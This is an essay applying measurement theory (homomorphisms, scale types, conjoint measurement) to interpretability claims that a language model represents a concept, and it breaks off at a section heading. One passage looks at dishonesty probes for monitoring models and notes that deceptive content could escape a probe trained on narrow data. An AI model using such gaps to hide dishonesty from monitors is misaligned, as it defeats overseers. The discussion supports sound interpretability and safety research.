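# What Justifies Saying That an AI Model Represents a Human Concept: Criteria from Measurement Theory

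## What is being claimed when a model is said to represent a concept?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, often report that a model represents a human concept, such as truth, size, an emotion or a place. Their evidence is usually either that they can read the concept off the model's internal numbers, or that they can change those numbers and watch the output change to match. Measurement theory, an older body of work in mathematics, psychology and the philosophy of science, examines what justifies using numbers to represent lengths, temperatures or loudness. It offers explicit criteria for the claim that a model represents a concept.

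### The basic vocabulary

A language model passes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation* and written h. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each activation has 8,192 entries. A list of numbers is also a vector, so we can picture an activation as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. An arrow in that space is called a *direction*.

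A *linear probe* is a formula for reading a concept from an activation h. It uses a vector w, which has one weight for each entry of h, and computes w·h by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, often with a constant. The researcher fits w so that the formula gives the right answers for activations where those answers are already known. *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025) describes probes that sort words into big and small, with one probe for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white pieces were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached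 99%.

*Steering* changes the activation instead of reading it. The researcher picks a direction v, replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model runs, and observes the output. The number α sets the strength of the change. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built each direction from ten pairs of opposites. They subtracted the activation for one word in each pair from the activation for the other, such as "ugly" from "beautiful", and averaged the differences. They then added the direction to the activation for a word like "piano" and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with that word. Steering along one direction also shifted the model's answers on other scales, and the shift was larger when the two scales' directions were more closely aligned.

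A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions without using labels. It is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, while keeping most of the weights at zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the underlying idea as f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the activation for input x, the columns of A are the directions and z(x) holds the weights, few of which are non-zero. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the inputs that give it a large weight. A well-known one, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, has a large weight on inputs about the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing that weight makes the model write about the bridge.

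All three methods rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*. Informally, the hypothesis is that each concept has its own vector and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it this way. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that use the term up to December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They also distinguish a strong version, on which every concept the network uses has a direction, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version has known counterexamples (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle), and the weak one is hard to refute. Neither version helps explain what it means for a model to represent a concept, because the hypothesis itself uses the word "represent".

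### Four claims about the size of animals

Animal size is a good running example because people mostly agree on which animals are larger. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) used GloVe, a table that gives each word one vector of 300 numbers based on the words it occurs with. They drew a line from words like "small" to words like "large", projected the animal names onto it, and compared their positions with ratings from 25 people. The correlation was 0.67, and 74% of animal pairs were in the same order as in the human ratings, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same method applied to weight gave a correlation of 0.07 and matched the human order for 51% of pairs, although heavy animals are mostly large.

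The claim that a language model represents the sizes of a mouse, a cat, a horse and an elephant could mean at least four things.

Saying that a model represents size could mean that a probe can read size off the model's activations. This readout claim is modest, because a probe can separate small animals from big ones without ordering them by size. For example, it might return 0.4 for the mouse, 0.1 for the cat, 3.0 for the horse and 2.0 for the elephant. A cut-off at 1 classifies all four correctly, but the probe scores the mouse above the cat and the horse above the elephant.

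The structure claim is stronger. It is that the activations keep the order of the sizes, or even their spacing. Spacing can be measured in differences or in ratios. The difference in kilograms between a horse and an elephant is much larger than the difference between a mouse and a cat, but the ratio is much smaller, since an elephant weighs about ten times as much as a horse and a cat weighs a couple of hundred times as much as a mouse. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested which kind of spacing better describes the activations of two models with seven to eight billion parameters, using numbers, durations and distances. At every layer in the main analysis, the gaps between activations matched ratios better than differences.

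A third reading is that the model *uses* this structure when it produces an answer. Cacioli's results show that this claim can fail even where the claim about structure holds. Both models had orderly spacing for durations and distances, but did no better than chance at picking the greater of two durations or distances. For numbers, Cacioli also pushed the activations along the direction that tracked magnitude. This had about four times the effect of a push in a random direction in early layers, where the spacing was weakest, and about 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where it was clearest. The pushes were all along a straight line, so the later layers may still use the structure in a way this test would miss.

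Last comes the uniqueness claim, that *this* direction carries size and no other does. People rarely state it, but the phrase "the size direction" assumes it. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) compares two size directions over thirteen animals, one built from seed words and one adjusted with human ratings. The seed-word direction has the ant as the third-largest animal, behind only the mammoth and the whale. The adjusted direction puts it between the hamster and the crow. (People put it second from the bottom.)

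Even with perfect data, two different vectors can reasonably be called the direction for a concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that a model adds when a concept is present from the vector that a probe needs to read the concept back. Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations adds size along (1, 0) and danger along (1, 1), so an elephant with size 4 and danger 3 has the activation 4·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (7, 3). To recover size, the probe has to cancel the contribution of danger, which it does with the weights (1, −1), since 7 − 3 = 4. The weights (0, 1) recover danger. Steering by adding (1, 0) to the activation gives (8, 3), an elephant with size 5 and the same danger. Steering with the probe's weights for size, (1, −1), gives (8, 2), an elephant with size 6 and danger 2.

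The word "represents" shifts between these claims unnoticed. Grand and colleagues conclude that the geometry of word embeddings "explicitly represents a wealth of context-dependent world knowledge". Their evidence is about readout and order. The question of use does not arise, because a table of word vectors has no later layers. Readers who apply the phrase to a language model will take it as a claim about what the model does. Lee and colleagues find much the same confusion throughout the literature on linear representations, where results about whether a concept is decodable are treated as results about whether the model's computation depends on it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, say that the hypothesis is a family of claims and not a single one.

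### How researchers apply the word

This loose use of "represent" is older than language models. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) reports a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. Each read four short accounts of experiments in which part of the brain responds to pictures, typically of faces, and rated six descriptions of what that part was doing, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions treat the activity as standing for something ("represents", "is about", "identifies"), two are causal ("responds to", "processes"), and the sixth is "carries information".

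The accounts varied in whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area, whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses, and whether readers were told that the area fed into a wider network for recognising faces. One account, in which a face area responded once to a house, had only one version.

A very large majority answered yes when the survey asked whether cognition involves representations. Given an actual case, they hedged. The average answer for "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers bunched around that midpoint instead of splitting into two camps. The causal wordings did better. Psychologists were readier to say "represents" when the area responded to faces alone, but the survey found no clear effect of this kind among neuroscientists. Whether the area had a function in a wider network made no detectable difference to "represents"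 at all. Nor would neuroscientists and psychologists call the response to the house a misrepresentation, although philosophers largely agree that whatever can represent can also misrepresent. (Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they cannot be mistaken about it.)

These judgements were about brains, and the lukewarm answers may partly reflect how little detail the accounts gave. Even so, the finding about function makes it harder to settle the matter by appeal to ordinary scientific usage, because function is roughly what separates the use claim from the readout claim. The misplaced ant shows how the problem about error arises for networks. If the seed-word direction represents size, the embedding is wrong about ants. If the direction only correlates with size, the ant's position is a point where the correlation is poor, not an error.

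### Why coactivation is too weak

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes a firmer rule, under which a part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must coactivate with the concept, becoming active when the model is given instances of the concept. It must also play the concept's functional role, so that removing or altering the part removes or alters the concept's contribution to the model's predictions.

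The argument for the second condition starts from network dissection, a method that matches single units of an image classifier to concepts. The method compares the region of a picture where a unit is most active with the region a person has marked as, say, an airplane. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Freiesleben objects that a score of 4% counted as a match, that even the showcase units reached only about 30%, and that as many as 37 units in one network matched "airplane". When researchers later removed units, accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

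Freiesleben infers from this that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, and therefore that they do not represent airplanes. This inference is weak because, if the units are redundant, we would expect removing a few to cause only small losses, while removing all of them might do severe harm. The objection to coactivation still holds, though, because we could not tell from any amount of data on when the units are active which of these two possibilities is true.

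Another of Freiesleben's cases applies to directions as well as to single units. Suppose a researcher fits a direction for "basketball" on pictures in which basketballs are the only orange things. The direction may track the color orange. If it does, it will coactivate perfectly with basketballs in those pictures, but it will also activate when the model is shown other orange things, such as the fruit.

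Freiesleben's two conditions amount to a readout claim and a use claim. They leave out order and spacing, which is reasonable for a concept like airplane but less so for one like size. They also do not require checking whether some other part of the model would meet them equally well.

### What hangs on the difference

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour as one of the field's goals. A probe for dishonesty is the obvious tool for this. Such a probe might separate honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly on the examples its makers collected.

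If the dishonest answers in that collection were also the false ones, the probe may have found falsehood instead of dishonesty, as the basketball probe found orange. It would then flag honest mistakes and miss misleading answers made up of true sentences. If it does track dishonesty, the readout claim is enough for an operator who only wants to flag suspicious answers for a person to read, provided the answers in deployment resemble those in the collection. Sending the worst cases to the reader first also requires the scores to rank answers by how dishonest they are. Reporting that a new version of the model is "half as dishonest on average" further requires meaningful spacing between scores and a meaningful zero. Suppressing dishonesty by deleting the direction requires the use claim.

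Inferring that a model was honest because a dishonesty probe did not fire is both the most tempting inference and the most demanding. It holds only if dishonesty cannot appear in the activations in any form other than the one the probe detects. This is a uniqueness claim, and the probe's accuracy has no bearing on it.

Experiments on the model must determine whether it uses a direction. For structure, measurement theory asks which relations among things are preserved by the numbers assigned to them. For the animals, this might be only "larger than", or it might include how much larger. A mapping that preserves all the chosen relations is called a homomorphism. For uniqueness, the question is which other numbers would preserve those relations equally well. If only order matters, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 5, 6, 90 are equally good sizes for the mouse, the cat, the horse and the elephant. The horse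 is halfway between the cat and the elephant in the first set but not in the second, so "halfway" describes the choice of numbers rather than the animals.

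## What must hold before numbers can represent anything?

"Halfway" would describe the animals themselves if we could compare the gaps between them as well as the animals. The representational theory of measurement states the conditions such comparisons must meet before numbers can represent them, and how much freedom they leave in the choice of numbers. The theory began with nineteenth-century studies of length and weight. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science began work in 1932 and reported in 1940 without agreeing on whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, which gave psychologists a reason to develop the theory further. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set it out at length in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

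### Structures and mappings

*Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (Scott and Suppes, 1958) gives the formal definitions. A *relational structure* is a set of things together with one or more relations on them, written ⟨A, R₁, …, Rₙ⟩. For the animals, A contains the mouse, the cat, the horse and the elephant, and the only relation might be "at least as large as", written ≿. A relation can also link more than two things, such as the four in "the gap between a and b is at least as big as the gap between c and d". An operation such as joining can be written as a relation among three things, "a joined to b matches c".

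The representing structure is usually a set of numbers with relations of its own, such as ≥. Formally, a homomorphism is a function f from the things to the numbers such that, for every relation R in the first structure and its partner S in the second,

R(a, b, …) if and only if S(f(a), f(b), …).

For size, this means that a ≿ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b). The probe that scored the mouse above the cat does not give a homomorphism. Two things may share a number, as two rods of the same length do. If no two things share a number, the homomorphism is also an *isomorphism*.

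The "only if" half is easy to overlook. Suppes points out in *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure* that algebraists usually require only that f(a) ≥ f(b) whenever a ≿ b. A function that gave every animal the number 7 would pass that test, since 7 ≥ 7. It would fail the two-way test, because the mouse's number is at least as great as the elephant's, but the mouse is not at least as large as the elephant.

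A *representation theorem* establishes that every structure satisfying certain axioms has a homomorphism into a particular numerical structure. The axioms describe the things being measured, so we can check at least some of them before we assign any numbers. A *uniqueness theorem* establishes how any two such homomorphisms must be related. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, treat these as the two fundamental problems for any measurement procedure.

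We have to choose the numerical relations in advance, or the existence of a homomorphism means nothing. Suppose we number the mouse 3, the cat 1, the horse 4 and the elephant 2. We can then invent a relation that orders these numbers 2, 4, 1, 3 from highest to lowest, and the numbering will preserve the order of size. Scott and Suppes observe that some numerical structure will fit any countable set of data, but that the structure may be "so bizarre as to be of no practical value". A claim that numbers represent something is informative only if it names familiar relations, such as ≥ or addition. Suppes and Zinnes admit that nobody has a precise account of which relations are acceptable.

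### Length

The mathematician Otto Hölder published axioms for quantities like length in 1901, improving on work by Helmholtz from 1887. Michell and Ernst (1996) translated the first part into English in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*. Given a large stock of straight rods, we can compare any two by laying them side by side with one pair of ends level and looking at the other ends. We write a ≿ b if b does not stick out beyond a, a ≻ b if a sticks out beyond b, and a ~ b if neither sticks out. We combine two rods by laying them end to end in a straight line, and treat the result, a∘b, as another rod.

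The aim is to give every rod a positive number f(a) such that

a ≿ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b), and f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b).

In the form given by Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, the axioms that guarantee this are as follows.

- Weak order: if a ≿ b and b ≿ c, then a ≿ c, and for any two rods either a ≿ b or b ≿ a (or both).
- Commutativity and associativity: a∘b ~ b∘a, and (a∘b)∘c ~ a∘(b∘c). The order and grouping in which we join rods make no difference to the total.
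- Monotonicity: a ≿ b if and only if a∘c ≿ b∘c. Adding the same rod to both sides does not change the comparison.
- Positivity: a∘a ≻ a. Two copies of a rod are longer than one.
- Solvability: if a ≻ b, there is a rod c so short that a ≻ b∘c.
- Archimedean axiom: for any rods a and b, enough copies of a joined together are longer than b.

All of these except solvability follow from the representation. For instance, if lengths add like numbers, grouping cannot matter, because it does not matter in addition. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, call such axioms necessary, and one clear violation would rule out an additive representation. They call solvability a structural axiom, because it only ensures that the set of rods is varied enough for the proof. If every rod were a whole number of centimetres long, the lengths would still add correctly, but solvability would fail, because joining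 a rod to the 1 cm rod would never give a length below 2 cm.

The proof that f exists, which Suppes and Zinnes outline, also gives a method of measuring. We choose any rod e as the unit. To measure a rod a, we compare n copies of a, laid end to end, with m copies of e laid the same way, for different values of n and m. Whenever the copies of a are together no longer than the copies of e, we write down the fraction m/n. Then f(a) is the greatest number that does not exceed any of these fractions.

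Suppose e is a centimetre long and a is an inch long. One copy of a is longer than two copies of e but not longer than three, so f(a) is between 2 and 3. Ten copies of a are longer than 25 copies of e but not longer than 26, so f(a) is between 2.5 and 2.6. A hundred copies of a exactly match 254 copies of e, so f(a) is 2.54. The Archimedean axiom ensures that there is always an upper limit, because enough copies of e will be at least as long as any number of copies of a.

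Suppose another assignment g also preserves comparisons and sums, and let g(e) = α. If g(a) were less than α·f(a), we could choose a fraction m/n between g(a)/α and f(a). Because m/n is less than f(a), n copies of a must be longer than m copies of e. Because g preserves comparisons and sums, n·g(a) must then be greater than m·α, so g(a)/α is greater than m/n, which contradicts our choice of m/n. A similar contradiction follows if g(a) is greater than α·f(a), so g(a) = α·f(a) for every rod a. Two people who measure the same rods correctly can therefore differ only in their unit, and any positive multiple of f also preserves comparisons and sums.

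This result depends on using addition to represent joining. Suppes and Zinnes show that multiplication would work equally well. If we replace each length by 2 raised to that length, rods of length 1, 2 and 3 get the numbers 2, 4 and 8, and joining the first two gives 2 × 4 = 8. A change of unit that doubles every length now turns 2, 4 and 8 into 4, 16 and 64, so it raises the numbers to a power instead of multiplying them by a constant. The longest rod's number is three times the shortest's under addition and four times it under multiplication. Comparing the rods shows only that three copies of the shortest match the longest, and both sets of numbers preserve that.

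Few people measure in this laborious way. A kitchen scale measures a steak's weight by how far a spring stretches. Its readings count as weights because somebody has compared them with those of a more basic procedure. Suppes and Zinnes call this *pointer measurement*, and complain that the behavioural sciences often use instruments, such as mental tests and questionnaires, whose readings don't correspond to any justified assignment of numbers. A linear probe is also a kind of pointer. Fitting it to examples labelled "big" and "small" gives us a reason to read its output as "big" or "small", but not yet as a length or a weight.

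### Order without addition

Scratching minerals against each other lets us rank them by hardness, but we cannot join two minerals to make one whose hardness is the sum of theirs. When we can only rank things, weak order is the only axiom left.

For a finite set, this axiom is enough. Suppes proves it by grouping things that tie, arranging the groups from lowest to highest, and numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another assignment preserves the ranking exactly when it is an increasing function of this one. This is why 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 5, 6, 90 were equally good sizes for the animals.

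Even a consistent ranking of infinitely many things may not fit on the number line. Suppes gives the example of ranking all the points in a plane by their first coordinate, using the second only to break ties. Each value of the first coordinate would need its own non-overlapping stretch of the number line. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, but there are more values of the first coordinate than fractions.

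Ties can cause problems in small sets too. A listener may hear no difference in pitch between one tone and a slightly higher second tone, or between the second and a slightly higher third, yet hear that the third is higher than the first. This violates the weak order axiom, which requires ties to be transitive. Luce proposed weaker axioms that allow this. Scott and Suppes prove that any finite set satisfying them can be assigned numbers such that a is noticeably higher than b exactly when f(a) > f(b) + 1. This representation has no simple uniqueness theorem, so even when suitable numbers are proven to exist, it can be unclear how much we can infer from them.

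### Comparing differences

A ranking contains no information about spacing. One way to get some is to compare pairs. Let ab stand for the amount by which a exceeds b, and suppose we can judge whether ab is at least as great as cd. We want numbers such that

ab ≿ cd if and only if f(a) − f(b) ≥ f(c) − f(d).

The comparisons of pairs must form a weak order. They must also fit together in the following way:

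if ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′.

If both parts of one interval are at least as great as the matching parts of another, the first interval as a whole is at least as great as the second. This follows from the representation, because adding f(a) − f(b) ≥ f(a′) − f(b′) to f(b) − f(c) ≥ f(b′) − f(c′) cancels f(b) on the left and f(b′) on the right, leaving f(a) − f(c) ≥ f(a′) − f(c′). Placing intervals next to each other serves the same purpose here as joining rods did for length.

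People's judgements need not satisfy this condition. In one old method, a listener picks the tone midway between two others. Suppose the listener hears five tones in rising order and puts the second midway between the first and third, the third midway between the second and fourth, and the fourth midway between the third and fifth. If these judgements reflect numerical positions of the tones, the listener must also put the third midway between the first and fifth. Suppes and Zinnes remark that experimenters too seldom check this, and that without the check they have no real guarantee that they have built a scale.

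If f preserves the comparisons of differences, then so does r·f + s for any positive number r and any number s. The shift s disappears when we subtract, and multiplying by r scales every difference by the same factor. Proving that no other assignments work requires further axioms. Suppes and Zinnes assume that any two things have a third midway between them, and they add a continuity condition and a version of the Archimedean axiom. Alternatively, the set can be finite if neighbouring things are equally spaced.

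Without such assumptions, a small set leaves more freedom in choosing the numbers. Suppes and Zinnes give an example in which four things can be numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 1, 2, 5 and 15. The six differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 in the first case and 1, 3, 4, 10, 13 and 14 in the second. The pairs of things rank in the same order by difference in both cases, so both sets of numbers preserve every comparison of differences. But the gap between the top two is twice the gap between the middle two in the first set, and more than three times it in the second. Even complete and error-free comparisons of the gaps between a mouse, a cat, a horse and an elephant might therefore not determine the relative sizes of the gaps. With twenty or more things, and no very large or very small gaps, the remaining freedom can be small.

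### Getting spacing from order

Norman Campbell, a physicist on the British committee, held that fundamental measurement needs an operation like joining rods. Psychology had no such operation, and most of the committee concluded that fundamental measurement of sensations was impossible. The clearest counterexample to Campbell's requirement is *additive conjoint measurement*, which Debreu and then Luce and Tukey developed independently in the 1960s.

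It applies where two factors affect one attribute. The loudness of a tone, for example, depends on its intensity and its frequency. Write (a, x) for the tone with intensity a and frequency x, and suppose that a listener can only say which of two tones is louder. We want one function f for intensity and another, g, for frequency, such that

(a, x) ≿ (b, y) if and only if f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y).

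The listener's ranking has to be a weak order. It also has to satisfy *independence*, which means that if one intensity is louder than another at some frequency, it is at least as loud at every other frequency, and likewise for frequencies at a fixed intensity. A further condition, *double cancellation*, is less obvious:

if (a, y) ≿ (b, x) and (b, z) ≿ (c, y), then (a, z) ≿ (c, x).

To see why, suppose f and g exist. Then f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x), and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y). Adding these and cancelling f(b) and g(y) from both sides leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion. Luce and Suppes use a version with "equally loud" in place of "at least as loud" and call it the Thomsen condition.

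A ranking can look orderly and still break this condition. Suppose that a listener ranks nine tones from 1 (softest) to 9 (loudest).

| Intensity | Low frequency | Middle frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Strong | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. The weak middle-frequency tone (rank 3) is louder than the medium low-frequency tone (2), and the medium high-frequency tone (8) is louder than the strong middle-frequency tone (7). By double cancellation, the weak high-frequency tone should be at least as loud as the strong low-frequency tone, but it is quieter (4 versus 5). Therefore, we cannot assign numbers to the three intensities and three frequencies so that their sums reproduce this ranking.

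The axioms again include an Archimedean condition and a requirement that the factors vary finely enough. When the axioms hold, the ranking fixes the spacing within each factor. If going from weak to medium intensity exactly makes up for going from high to middle frequency, and going from medium to strong intensity exactly makes up for the same change in frequency, then the two steps in intensity are equal. The listener does not have to compare two differences or add anything to establish this.

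If the functions f and g work, any other pair that works must have the form r·f + s and r·g + t, with r positive. The zero for each factor can be chosen separately, but both factors must use the same unit. For example, if a step in intensity is worth 2 and a step in frequency is worth 1, multiplying only the frequency numbers by 3 would wrongly make the frequency step matter more.

### Scale types and meaningful claims

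In response to the committee, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed classifying measurements by which changes to the numbers preserve what they record. These changes are called *admissible transformations*, and the set of them determines the scale type.

| Scale type | What the numbers typically preserve | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | which things are the same | any one-to-one change | numbers on football shirts |
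| Ordinal | order | any increasing function | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | order and relative differences | multiply by a positive number and add any number | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | multiply by a positive number | length |

An admissible transformation changes the numbers without changing the things they describe. Luce and Suppes warn that this is easy to confuse with changing the things themselves. A cube with 4-yard sides also has 12-foot sides, so going from 4 to 12 only changes the unit. Stretching the sides to 12 yards also multiplies the number by three, but it produces a different cube.

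Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical claim *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of its numbers. For example, "The mouse is larger than the elephant" is false but still meaningful on an ordinal scale, because it is false for every order-preserving set of numbers.

"Twice as hot" fails this test for ordinary thermometers. Temperatures of 10 °C and 20 °C are 50 °F and 68 °F, so the second number is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times it in Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences pass the test. If the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C one day and from 20 °C to 25 °C the next, the first rise is twice the second, and it is still twice the second in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. This is because replacing each temperature x by rx + s multiplies every difference by r, which cancels when we divide one difference by another.

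Ratios of Celsius temperatures are not meaningful because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale's zero is not, so its ratios are meaningful, and they show that 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C. We can't tell whether a ratio is meaningful from the numbers alone, because we also have to know which structure they represent. Suppes and Zinnes make this point formally by defining a scale as the structure of the things being measured, the numerical structure, and the mapping between them.

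Comparisons of averages can mislead on an ordinal scale, where only the order of the scores matters. Suppose that two items in one group have the scores 1 and 5, and two in another group have the scores 2 and 3. The first group has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. We can replace the scores 1, 2, 3 and 5 with 1, 4, 5 and 6 without changing the order of the items. The first group then has 1 and 6, with an average of 3.5, and the second has 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so the second group now has the higher average.

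Comparisons of medians are more robust to increasing transformations than comparisons of averages. Luce and Suppes compare the scores 1, 4, 5 with 2, 3, 6, where the second group has the higher average. An increasing transformation turns these into 1, 5, 6 and 2, 2.1, 6.1, which gives the first group the higher average. The first group has the higher median both before and after the transformation.

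Suppes and Zinnes insist that meaningfulness belongs to a whole statement, so a scale does not forbid particular kinds of arithmetic. "January was warmer on average than February" has the same truth value in Celsius and Fahrenheit, although calculating the averages involves adding temperatures. A claim that the temperatures of two days add up to more than the temperature of a third may not. For days at 1 °C, 1 °C and 3 °C, it is false in Celsius but true in Fahrenheit, because 33.8 + 33.8 is more than 37.4. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results and saw no point in outlawing it. Narens and Luce say that it is unclear when invariance is an adequate criterion of meaning, so keeping the same truth value across scales may not be enough.

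Knowing which scale type we have is harder. For the *sone scale* of loudness, observers judged the loudness ratios of pairs of tones, and Stevens classed the result as a ratio scale. Narens and Luce reply that scale type is a theoretical property, which intuition about a procedure cannot establish. We need axioms for the procedure and evidence that they hold. Narens later supplied axioms for judgements of this sort, with two testable consequences. Suppose a listener produces a tone twice as loud as a given one, then a tone three times as loud as that. Doing the two steps in the opposite order should lead to the same tone, and so should a single instruction to make the original six times as loud. Luce and Suppes report that experiments by Ellermeier and Faulhammer confirmed the prediction about order and clearly refuted the one about multiplying. The listeners used the number words systematically,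 but "two" and "three" did not combine to give "six".

Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, generalises this complaint. Michell distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to estimate its magnitude. He argues that psychologists take on both when they claim to measure something, but have defined measurement in a way that draws attention away from the scientific task. Others dispute the theory's account of measurement, including its treatment of error.

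### Representing things in a space

A homomorphism can map objects to vectors as well as to single numbers. Suppes and Zinnes extend the definition this way, with relations such as "x is at least as near to y as to z". In their example, preference, we try to place people and, say, dishes in a space so that each person prefers the nearer of any two dishes.

If each person prefers the dishes nearest to them, placing everyone on a line restricts the preferences we can represent. With three dishes, the middle one is never the farthest from anybody, so at least one dish must be nobody's last choice. A plane removes this restriction, because we can put the three dishes at the corners of a triangle and find a place for a person with any of the six possible rankings. In general, n dishes fit in n − 1 dimensions whatever people prefer, as long as each person's preferences form a weak order. So we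 learn something about the preferences from the existence of a spatial representation only if the space has fewer than n − 1 dimensions, and activations with thousands of entries have more than enough dimensions to fit any such preferences.

Spaces have admissible transformations too. Sliding, turning, reflecting or evenly enlarging a whole arrangement of points doesn't change how any two distances compare. In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein defined geometric properties as those that transformations like these leave unchanged. Angles and ratios of distances are geometric in this sense, but a point's first coordinate is not, because it depends on where we draw the axes.

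Some relations fit a curved arrangement better than a line. The days of the week, for example, follow one another in a loop. If we number them from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the step from Sunday to Monday goes back by six, while every other step goes forward by one. If we place them at seven evenly spaced points on a circle, all the steps are equal, and rotating the circle changes every day's coordinates but not the order of the days.

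## Which relations must the activations preserve, and do they?

Measuring a rod starts from comparisons anyone can make and ends with a number that represents its length. To say that a language model represents a concept in the same sense, we need to know what is being mapped, what it is mapped to, and which relations the mapping should preserve.

### From things to activations

The mapping runs from instances of a concept to activations. For size, the instances are animals, and human judgement fixes the relations among them, such as "at least as large as". The function f takes each animal to the activation that the model computes when it reads the animal's name. (The model computes a different activation for "elephant" in every sentence, so researchers usually fix the sentence or average over many.)

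As with numbers, we have to choose the relations among the activations in advance, because we could always invent one that fits. We can sensibly allow only relations that the model's later layers could compute. Those layers take weighted sums of an activation's entries, compare the sums with thresholds and, in attention heads, multiply one token's activation by another's. The relation "w·h is at least as great for the horse as for the cat" is therefore acceptable, but one that we can only write as a list of animal pairs is not, because the list itself would supply the order.

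A probe comes after this mapping and turns activations into numbers. Its outputs always satisfy the axioms for order and for differences, because the order of real numbers is transitive and their differences add up consistently. Checking the outputs against these axioms therefore doesn't test the probe. Even the probe that scored the mouse above the cat passes, and so would a probe with random weights. The axioms can fail only when the comparisons come from something other than the probe. People could judge pairs of animals, or the model could answer "Which is larger?" for every pair, and its answers might violate transitivity.

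The order must also hold for animals that weren't used to choose the weights, or the direction must be found without using the order. Otherwise, getting the right order isn't enough, because if no animal's activation is a weighted combination of the others, weights in a space of 8,192 dimensions can be chosen to produce any of the 6.2 billion possible orders of thirteen animals.

Size is only one kind of concept. This table lists eight structures that a concept may have, with what each would require.

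| Structure | Condition on the things | Geometry that would preserve it | What we could change freely (scale type) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "same kind as" is symmetric and transitive | separate regions | the labels (nominal) |
| Order | comparisons form a weak order | positions along a direction | any increasing function (ordinal) |
| Spacing | comparisons of gaps also fit together | positions on a line, with matching gaps | unit and zero (interval) |
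| Cycle | equal steps that return to the start | a ring | the starting point (rotation) |
| Hierarchy | "every a is a b" is transitive and never runs both ways between different concepts | nested regions, or a shared part plus a refinement | anything that keeps inclusion (a partial ordinal scale) |
| Combination of attributes | independence and double cancellation | one vector per attribute value, added together | a zero for each attribute and one shared unit (interval) |
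| Similarity | symmetry and the triangle inequality | distances between points | position, rotation, reflection and overall size |
| Degree of belief | comparisons of likelihood respect logic | numbers from 0 to 1 that add up over exclusive possibilities | nothing (absolute) |

### Categories

Representing a category requires the least structure in the activations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove when linear boundaries can separate a category's members from non-members. For a finite set of examples, a single linear boundary works exactly when the smallest convex region containing the members and the smallest containing the non-members share no points. Several boundaries used together work when the members' region contains no non-members.

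They illustrate this with clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single boundary learned by a sparse autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.405, while seven boundaries together reached 0.887. F1 combines the share of selected points that belong to the category with the share of the category that is selected, and a perfect score is 1. A model can therefore keep a category distinct without having a single direction for it.

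Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, claim more specifically that the vectors for kinds of animal, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a solid figure. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that random, nonsensical categories form such figures too. We should expect this, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. The figure shows only that the model distinguishes the four kinds, which is a nominal fact, and not how they are related.

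### Order

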